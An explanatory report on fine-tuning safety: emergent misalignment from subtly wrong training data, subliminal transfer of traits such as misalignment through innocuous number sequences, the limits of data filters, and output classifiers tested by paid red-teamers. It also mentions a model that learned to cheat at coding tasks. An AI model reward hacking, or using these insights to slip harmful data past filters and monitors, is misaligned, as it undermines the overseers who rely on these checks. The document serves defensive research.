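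In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the effect was limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question they collected a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch by reading the data.

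The team repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and found about as much misalignment, so weakened refusals can't be the cause. The team's explanation starts with pretraining, when the model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. Fine-tuning must then make thousands of wrong answers about cars more likely. Strengthening a general tendency to write like a bad character makes them all more likely at once, whereas the alternative is to teach the model many separate errors. That general tendency also affects the model's answers on other subjects.

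Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret, to compare the features before and after training. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. These interventions are good evidence that the feature helps cause the misaligned behaviour, but they don't fully explain why training strengthens the feature.

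Costa and Vicente have since reproduced the effect on larger and newer models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used the original code datasets and the original eight questions, with GPT-4o scoring each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment:

| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
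| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered every score by at least 25 points. Training on secure code also lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points. Without this control, researchers would have attributed all of the damage to the security flaws, when any training on code might have caused some of it.

The effect is less reliable when people wrote the training data. In nearly all the datasets above, a language model was prompted to write the answers. When Wang and colleagues trained on wrong answers from people, they found broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant features in four open-weight models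 to web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on synthetic questions and answers made from the same content did. An insurer that trains on letters its employees wrote is probably at lower risk than one that trains on examples written by a model.

Diluting the bad data also helps. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice mixed with ordinary chat. Only one showed significant misalignment, in 18% of its answers. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Misaligned models also misbehave more on some questions than on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the original model's internal response to a question partly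 predicts how badly the tuned model will answer it.

### Subliminal learning

A careful enough expert could have objected to the insecure code and the bad advice, but the training data in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) contained nothing objectionable.

Researchers instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A program removed every response that contained anything except numbers in the right format. The researchers then fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher with no special preference didn't have this effect.

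Misalignment, a more worrying trait, passed to students in the same way. The team used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Traits also passed through computer code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Neither human readers nor language models could find the trait in the data. Putting the number sequences into a model's prompt, instead of training on them, didn't pass on the preference, which suggests that the numbers have no hidden meaning that a model can read.

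Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small step to reduce some loss $L_T$, such as one that is low when a model prefers owls. Its parameters become $\theta_0 + \varepsilon \Delta_T$, where $\Delta_T = -\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$ and $\varepsilon$ is the step size. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on some inputs $x$, which can be any inputs.

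Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on $x$ change when its parameters change slightly. The teacher's step has changed its outputs by about $\varepsilon J(x) \Delta_T$. If the student reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the direction of its step is approximately

$$\Delta_S = \varepsilon \, \mathbb{E}_x\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right] \Delta_T$$

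The inner product of the two steps is then

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \varepsilon \, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert J(x) \Delta_T \rVert^2\right] \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Unless the inner product is exactly zero, a small enough step also reduces $L_T$. A student that copies the teacher's numbers therefore develops a slightly stronger preference for owls, because the parameters that changed the numbers also changed the preference.

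The argument holds only if the student and teacher start from the same parameters. If they don't, the matrix for the student's outputs differs from the teacher's. The final expression is then no longer a squared length and can be positive or negative, so imitation might strengthen or weaken the student's preference for owls.

Experiments support this. Traits generally did not pass between models with different origins, such as from GPT-4.1 nano to a Qwen model, but they did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share an initialization. The effect also appeared in small networks that classify handwritten digits. A student that saw only random noise, and copied only teacher outputs unrelated to digits, still learned to recognise more than half of real digits, but only when it had the same starting point as the teacher.

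The theorem covers a single small training step and a student trained on the teacher's full numerical outputs. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the student is trained only on the text that the teacher happened to write. The theorem makes the owl result much less mysterious, but it doesn't give the size of the effect, so nobody could have calculated the 60% from it.

It also fits the control that Fraser and colleagues ran. When a model trains on its own answers, the teacher is the unchanged original, so $\Delta_T$ is zero and there is no trait to pass on. By the same reasoning, an insurer that tunes GPT-4.1 on sample letters written by GPT-4.1 runs little risk of this kind. The risk is greater if the letters come from a tuned copy of GPT-4.1 that has acquired a bad trait. The letters could look the same in both cases, so the provider would have to ask where they came from.

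### What follows for a pointwise check

Suppose, as a simplification, that each example in a file of 10,000 pushes the model one unit towards or away from complying with harmful requests. If the directions are random, most of the pushes cancel out and the typical total is about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ units. If they all point towards compliance, the total is 10,000. The harm depends on how the examples add up, so a pointwise check, which scores each example separately, passes both files at any threshold above one unit, even though the second pushes the model a hundred times as far.

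Whether training data makes a model unsafe also depends on what else is in the file. Bad medical advice caused negligible misalignment when the researchers mixed it with ordinary chat, though the advice was as bad as before. The effect depends on the model too, as it did with the data meant to make models favour New York City. The same numbers can pass on a trait to one student model and leave another unchanged.

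A pointwise check could do better by estimating how each example will affect a particular model, as the gradient score of He and colleagues does, instead of judging the example's content. But a provider that rejected high-scoring examples would turn away many customers whose data contains lists and arithmetic, and Guo and colleagues found that even the lowest-scoring examples can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Tools that assess the dataset as a whole, which the next section examines, may be more promising.

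Researchers have shown that people can also produce such effects on purpose. Whether or not the customer is honest, a clean result from checking each example separately means that the file contains no openly harmful examples, but it is weak evidence about how the finished model will behave. It also leaves the customer with nothing to fix. When OpenAI's support staff advise someone to remove the problematic examples, they assume that particular examples are the problem, but a file like the insurer's may not contain any.

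## How much can better screening of training data detect?

A good screener can find nearly all the examples in a training file that a reader could recognize as bad. When bad examples look harmless, a screener has to examine how a model responds to them, and the methods for doing this are much less reliable.

### Filters that read each example

Many filters miss even openly harmful text. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, took 1,500 harmful questions with their answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and counted how many of them five moderation tools removed:

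| Filter | Removed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,108 | 73.9% |
| WildGuard | 1,075 | 71.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 860 | 57.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 771 | 51.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 602 | 40.1% |

The Moderation API's low score helps explain why files that customers had cleaned with it could still fail OpenAI's screening. All five tools are old, and current ones may well do better. The comparison covers only harmful questions, so it doesn't measure false positive rates.

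The team then mixed the 392 examples that GPT-4o had missed into ordinary training files and trained five small open-weight models on them. One file had 77,577 examples of turning questions into database queries, so the harmful examples made up only 0.5% of it. This is the share of 700 harmful test questions that each model answered harmfully after training on versions of that file:

| Model | Clean file | With the 392 missed | With all 1,500 |
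|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.5% | 46.6% | 62.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 27.6% | 59.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7% | 51.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 3.1% | 43.3% | 52.8% |

The filter removed 74% of the harmful examples but much less of the harm, because the first few examples do most of the damage. Training on 100 randomly chosen harmful examples raised Gemma's rate to 51.1%. If a better filter caught 1,400 of the 1,500 harmful examples, and the 100 it missed were as harmful as average, Gemma would be no safer than it was with GPT-4o as the filter. Llama 2 7B would be nearly safe, since 100 random examples raised its rate to only 2.2%. The examples that a filter misses are probably milder than average, since the 392 that GPT-4o missed did slightly less damage to Gemma than 100 random ones.

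These results apply to a provider that deletes the flagged examples and trains on the rest. OpenAI and Microsoft apply their rules to the whole file, so 1,108 flags might well have stopped this job there, though a false positive rate of 1% would have added 776 more flags.

Moderation classifiers also detect only the kinds of harm they were trained to detect. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) object in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* that such classifiers are expensive to train and limited to a fixed list of harms. A new list can fix an omission, such as the missing fraud category in Azure's checks, but only if someone thinks of the category first.

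### Persona vectors

A provider can look at the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text, instead of judging the text itself. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced one way to do this, using persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a plain description of the trait is enough to extract the vector automatically. The model produces some responses that show the trait and some that don't, and the vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

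To screen an example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the provider also has the model write its own answer $y'$ to the same prompt. Write $v$ for the persona vector and $a(x, y)$ for the model's activations on a prompt and answer. The score, which its inventors call the projection difference, is

$$v \cdot \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

Suppose an insurance clerk's curt reply to an angry letter measures 5 in the direction of malice, and the model's own reply to the same letter measures 4. Most of the 5 then comes from the anger in the letter. The score is the difference, 1, so training on the clerk's reply would push the model only slightly towards malice. If the clerk had written exactly what the model would have written, the score would be 0. This fits the earlier finding that training a model on its own answers does much less damage.

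*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested the projection difference along with a score that needs less compute, $v \cdot a(x, y)$, which leaves out the model's own answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on files in which half the examples were bad: malicious opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty maths. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. Both scores worked well for opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resembled the malice the scores were meant to detect. For faulty maths, which doesn't resemble malice even in the model's activations, the simpler score sometimes failed completely and the projection difference became less reliable.

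The team also tested the methods on OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people, of which about 2% to 3% is toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When the team trained only on the 5% of examples ranked safest by the score that takes less compute, the model still reached 67 for following instructions, and its malice score rose to only 0.8.

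That result is encouraging, but the harm was small to begin with. The result also depended on discarding 95% of the data, which is possible when the aim is to teach a general skill like following instructions. A customer who wants the model to learn the details of 10,000 insurance claims couldn't discard that much.

### Gradients and data attribution

Data attribution tries to find the training examples that caused a particular behaviour. The direct way is to leave out an example, train the model again and see what changes, but doing this for thousands of examples would cost far too much. An influence function estimates the result from gradients instead. For a behaviour $\phi$, such as the loss on a harmful answer, the influence of a training example $z$ is

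$$-\nabla \phi^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss around the model's current parameters. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix ignores this curvature and gives, apart from the sign, the inner product that He and colleagues used to rank Alpaca examples.

A single harmful answer represents a general trait poorly. Given a question about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, ordinary influence functions picked out training examples about legal terms and tax relief. Kowal and colleagues therefore replaced $\phi$ with the strength of the persona vector in the model's activations. This version, called Concept Influence, beat ordinary influence functions on all four kinds of bad data, but it took nearly 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference. They also showed that the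 projection difference is roughly a drastically simplified version of Concept Influence, which helps explain both its speed and its failures on unfamiliar data.

The evidence from real training data is mixed. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by a company that researches the inner workings of AI models, examined OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. In one training stage, OLMo learned from 378,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. After this stage, it complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused.

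Goodfire ran the model from before this stage on its own refusals and on the later model's harmful answers, then averaged the difference in activations to get a direction, called a probe. It ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between each pair's two answers matched the probe. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating the training cut the harmful behaviour by 63% without lowering the model's scores in maths or following instructions. Running the probe cost about $30. A gradient-based method cost about $320 and a language model judge about $500, and both reduced the behaviour less.

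In many of the top-ranked pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused. Swapping the labels instead of removing the pairs cut the behaviour by 78%. A careful reader could have spotted these errors, but only by searching through 378,000 pairs. The probe narrowed the search, though Goodfire could build it only after training had produced the bad behaviour. A provider could use it to clean the data for the next model, but not to screen a new customer's first file.

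Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found that filtering often doesn't help. They first tested their methods on an easy case, a file with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it considered worst:

| Method | Bad examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
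|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 49.7% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 70.8% | 29.2% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 32.4% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 23.6% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

The judge, a model that simply read each example, did best by a wide margin, because bad financial advice is recognisable as bad. The test made the task easier for every method by supplying the fact that exactly half of the file was bad, which a provider wouldn't normally know.

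A higher detection rate didn't always mean a safer model. The influence function found slightly more of the bad examples than the method based on changes in activations, but the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers. Some bad examples evidently do more damage than others, and the detection rate doesn't account for this.

Rosser and Lee also studied ordinary behaviors that OLMo 3 7B seemed to learn in fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training examples for each behavior, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained the model again. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples described feelings or concerns as valid, yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model's answers do so less often. Even deleting every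 bold marking from the data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of a general "assistant" character, and that almost any fine-tuning brings that character out. Models that they trained only on coding problems picked up many of the same habits. In a comment on their post, a reader who tried to reproduce one of their measurements of the model before fine-tuning got 69% instead of 29%. The reader may have used different questions, but the higher figure would fit Rosser and Lee's explanation.

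Refusal was the one clear exception, since removing the examples that taught it did weaken it. This makes the result easier to reconcile with Goodfire's, which also concerned refusals. Filtering can work when particular examples teach a behaviour, but it fails when the dataset as a whole brings out something the model had already learned.

### Forecasts for a whole dataset

Some researchers have tried to predict the combined effect of all the examples in a file. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the "toxic persona" feature in misaligned versions of GPT-4o and tested whether it could give early warning of misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on files of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones. Misalignment appeared in their tests only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while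 the misalignment score was still 0%.

The feature also perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the fields the researchers examined. It was more active in a model that had learned to cheat at coding tasks but scored 0% for misalignment. But the 5% signal comes from comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, so the provider has to train a model to get it. The researchers also point out that their case was easy because they knew what misbehaviour to look for and fine-tuning was brief. It is unclear what a provider should do about a file that activates the feature but produces a model that behaves well.

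In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predict, before any training, whether a given dataset will make a given model significantly worse in a given way. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery.

Their method combines four pieces of information. An AI agent reads a sample of 100 to 200 rows and reports any bad patterns. A second step uses the report to rate how strongly the data pushes towards the behaviour in question. The highest rating for any behaviour serves as a measure of general corruption. The other two pieces are how often the behaviour appeared in earlier training runs and how often the untrained model already shows it. A simple statistical model, fitted to results from weaker models and other datasets, turns all four into a probability.

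This method had an AUROC of 0.80 on models and datasets that were new to the forecaster. Leading language models given only a description and 100 examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The leading model that Ye and colleagues tested did better, probably because they asked it what kind of effect to expect, while Chen and colleagues asked whether an effect would be large enough to count. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when given the four pieces of information, so most of the method's improvement came from organising the evidence.

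An AUROC of 0.80 isn't enough for automatic rejection. The method was right 69.7% of the time on a test set in which half the cases were bad. Only about 22% of the original test cases were bad. If the method is equally accurate on good and bad cases, about six in ten of its warnings on that original set would be false. That share would be higher still for a fine-tuning service whose customers are mostly honest.

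Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset that passes OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. On their multiple-choice test, models trained on the cleaned data were at least as well behaved as those trained on data cleaned by an ordinary classifier. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the advantage over no cleaning was too small to be sure of.

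### Changing the training instead of the data

A filter either keeps or removes each example. A provider can instead keep all the examples and change the training to limit what the model learns from the bad ones.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, designed a defence of this kind for files that mix harmful examples with useful ones, whether on purpose or by accident. Before any customer arrives, the provider gives the model extra safety training, which adjusts its parameters so that harmful examples produce only small gradients. During fine-tuning, the model processes the customer's examples in small batches. For each example, the program compares the probability of the customer's answer $y_i$ with that of a standard refusal $y_r$:

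$$r_i = \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{p(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The weight $w_i$ determines how much example $i$ affects the model, and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose a batch contains two examples. One is a polite reply to a claimant, which the model is 20 times as likely to write as a refusal. The other is advice on forging a receipt, which is one-fifth as likely as a refusal. With $\tau = 1$, the weights are 20/20.2 and 0.2/20.2, or about 99% and 1%. The program recalculates the weights during training, and nobody has to set a threshold for harm.

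Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 800 maths problems and 200 harmful examples. After ordinary training, the model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of the test prompts. The extra safety training reduced this to 13.0%, and the weights reduced it further to 4.4%. A further step, which trained the model in advance to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update, reduced it to 1.2%. The model also got 15.1% of maths answers right, compared with 10.9% after ordinary training.

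The defence was much weaker on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where the model still answered harmfully 24.2% of the time, compared with 39.5% after ordinary training. The insurer's letters are more like these instructions than like maths problems. The weights also depend on the model's tendency to refuse. Questions about brakes and requests to continue a list of numbers don't call for refusal, so bad car advice and number sequences generated by a model with a preference for owls would probably keep their full weight.

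Other defences work on smaller units than a whole example. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) address examples that mix useful and harmful text in ways that are hard to separate. Their method compares a safe model with one whose safeguards they have removed. If the unsafe model gives a word a much higher probability than the safe one does, training on that word has almost no effect, while the model still learns from the rest of the example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar shift in filtering pretraining data, from whole documents to single words or parts of words. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead assume that nobody can separate out the harmful examples. Their method acts on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words, and penalises changes in it that tend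 to accompany learning harmful behaviour.

A provider can also repair a model after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues copied a small, selected set of parameters from the original model back into 125 fine-tuned models. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and performance on the customers' tasks fell by 2.93%.

### What a better classifier could and could not fix

Better classifiers should catch most of the openly harmful examples that older filters missed. They could also recognise more kinds of harm and more bad advice, including subtle errors that only an expert would notice today. The 97.3% detection rate for risky financial advice suggests that a strong general model can already do much of this without special training.

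A classifier that reads only the text can't account for differences between the models that will be trained on it. The same 100 harmful examples that severely misaligned Gemma barely affected Llama 2 7B. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that bad advice misaligned every model studied, but that the most damaging examples differed from model to model. The researchers also rated the examples for how wrong and how assertive they were. Filtering by these ratings worked less well than filtering by the examples' influence on the model, and the researchers couldn't identify what made the worst examples so harmful.

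Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model, so a warning about a very bad file will usually hold for several models. A provider also knows which model it is about to train, so it can examine that model's activations or gradients to help account for differences between models, though this takes more work than running one classifier for everyone.

Data is harder to screen when no reader can recover its meaning. Wang and colleagues built datasets meant to make models favour New York City and other subjects, and had people and language models remove anything related to those subjects. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o then detected none of the hidden preferences. A more capable reviewer might detect some, but only if the text contains recognisable signs of them.

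The team's own method doesn't read the text for meaning. It averages the untrained model's internal state at the end of each training example to get a summary $h$ of the dataset. It then adds a multiple of that summary, $\alpha h$, to the model's internal state while the model answers test questions, as a rough imitation of training. This is how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite, with the forecast beside the real result:

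| Subject | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast was in the right direction but far too low, and the New York City forecast was in the wrong direction. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because the team tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best. A provider couldn't choose $\alpha$ this way without already knowing the result it was trying to forecast. Every example in these files also carried the hidden preference, and a file that mixed them with ordinary examples would probably be harder to assess.

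The forecast for pandas took about seven and a half minutes on one chip, while training the model took 42 minutes. For a file of this size, a provider would do better to take the extra half hour to train the model and question it directly.

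## How does moderation of outputs work, and how much does it stop?

Output moderation checks the responses a model actually gives, so it doesn't have to predict them. In tests, the best filters stop nearly all attempts to get help with weapons of mass destruction, and on live traffic they refuse about one request in 2,000. Published results for other kinds of harm are weaker, and some harm doesn't show up in any single exchange.

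### From the prompt to the blocked response

A typical filter has one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. The prompt classifier runs first and can stop a request before the model writes anything. The response classifier catches requests that look innocent until the model answers them. If either score passes its threshold, the provider's software blocks the response, replaces it with a safer one, hands the request to a less capable model or sends the exchange to a human reviewer.

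OpenAI has measured both layers in its image generator. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and a separate model judged ten times whether each result broke the rules. It then checked which layer would have caught the bad ones. In "thinking" mode, the generator reasons about the request before it draws:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
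|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Detection rate, prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Detection rate, image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Detection rate, both together | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Bad images that both missed | 27 | 58 |

The image check caught more than the prompt check in both modes, but the prompt check still added 9 to 11 percentage points to the share caught. If the two had failed independently in standard mode, about 20 of the 685 bad images would have passed both checks. Instead 27 did, so the checks miss the same images slightly more often than chance would predict.

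The filters caught a smaller share of the bad images in thinking mode, but in both modes the bad images they missed made up just under 1% of all images. In thinking mode, the model answered most of the bad requests with harmless images, and the bad images that remained were apparently harder to catch, so a filter's detection rate also depends on the model it is used with.

How much moderation stops also depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 1.09% of adversarial prompts led to an unsafe image from the newer main model. Among the prompts that the model hadn't already handled safely, the filters stopped more than 99% of those for sexual content but only 78% of those for wrongdoing. The 78% figure seems to be based on only about 32 prompts, judging by the percentages.

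An image generator can finish the picture and check it before anyone sees it. Chatbot users expect to read the text as the model writes it, so a text filter either makes them wait or checks an unfinished response.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a filter that judges unfinished responses. The filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), is based on a "constitution", a list of written rules for what the model may and may not help with. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. Including permitted topics is essential for limiting wrongful refusals because it gives the classifier harmless examples close to the forbidden ones.

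The researchers gave these rules to a model that had not been trained to refuse requests. It wrote prompts on every topic in the rules, then harmful and harmless responses to them. The researchers translated and rephrased these examples to produce more, and added simulated attacks and a large pool of ordinary exchanges. They then fine-tuned Claude models on the labelled data to produce one classifier for prompts and one for responses. A provider can cover a new danger by writing new rules and repeating the process, without having to collect real examples of the harm.

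The response classifier works token by token, a token being a word or part of one. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete response will turn out harmful. For a response $t_{1:T}$ of $T$ tokens, with label $y = 1$ if the whole response is harmful and 0 otherwise, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

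The sum penalises the classifier at every position where its estimate is far from the final label. The first term keeps the classifier good at predicting the next token, which stops it from specialising too narrowly. $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term.

Once the score passes the threshold, the software stops the response and can't undo this if the next sentence turns out to be innocent. Whether a response is stopped therefore depends on its highest score so far, and the team gradually switched to training on that score. But a long harmless answer gives the classifier many chances to be wrong. If each token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, and these chances were independent, the filter would cut off about 1% of harmless 1,000-token responses.

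To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get all ten answered. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The best participant got six answers with about as much detail as an unguarded model's, counting all of that person's reports together.

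The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, a rate no commercial service could accept. The trial also exposed a fault in the surrounding software that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

The researchers then built a more practical version from a smaller model, with a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives on public test sets under fixed limits. This version covered only chemical weapons. On 5,681 attempts of kinds that the classifiers had not seen in training, the model refused over 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the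 model.

Those 19 refusals came from a filter for one subject. When applied to all four kinds of weapon, the team's improved method wrongly flagged about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The added refusals fell more heavily on people asking about chemistry, so an average over all users understates the effect on chemists.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a filter that lets some harmful answers through can still prevent most of the damage, because making a weapon takes many steps. In their rough model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's record. For a process with ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This treats the steps as independent, which overstates the filter's effect, since a method that works on one question will often work on the next. They present the model as an illustration,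 not an estimate.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's next version uses much less compute and is apparently harder to defeat. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the conversation. "Yes, twice that amount would be enough" is harmless in a conversation about baking but not in one about poisoning, and a classifier that reads only the response can't tell the two apart. The exchange classifier checks the prompt and then the response as the model writes it. This change required 50% more compute than the older design.

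To reduce compute, the team put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The smaller one uses about a third as much compute, checks all traffic, and passes on only the roughly 10% that looks suspicious. It can raise many false alarms because a flag at this stage leads to a second check, not a refusal. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this change reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

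The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. Goodfire's probe ranked training data, while this one watches the guarded model's activations as it writes. The model has already computed these numbers, so the probe only has to multiply each by a learned weight and add the results:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$ from every layer of the model, and a high $z_t$ indicates harm. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe for a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

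They averaged the score over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token can't stop a response. They also changed how the training treats the beginning of a response. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, and then one explains how to make a nerve agent and the other explains how to store bleach. A loss that counts every position equally pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, because half of the answers that start this way are harmful. Writing $\bar z_t$ for the averaged score, the new loss gives position $t$ the weight

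$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights differ. Positions with a low score hardly count, so the probe can treat the safety paragraph as harmless and react only when the nerve agent appears. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight, and the training corrects it strongly.

When the probe's score is high enough, a separate exchange classifier examines the conversation. The system then combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. This combination works better than two separate classifiers because a probe and a classifier tend to make different mistakes.

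Hired testers attacked each design with eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one method got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Design | Compute (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
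| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The vulnerability rates are based on very few cases. Testers found one vulnerability in the final design in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate they would have found about four, but the difference could be luck. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 at the older rate. However, the designs guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

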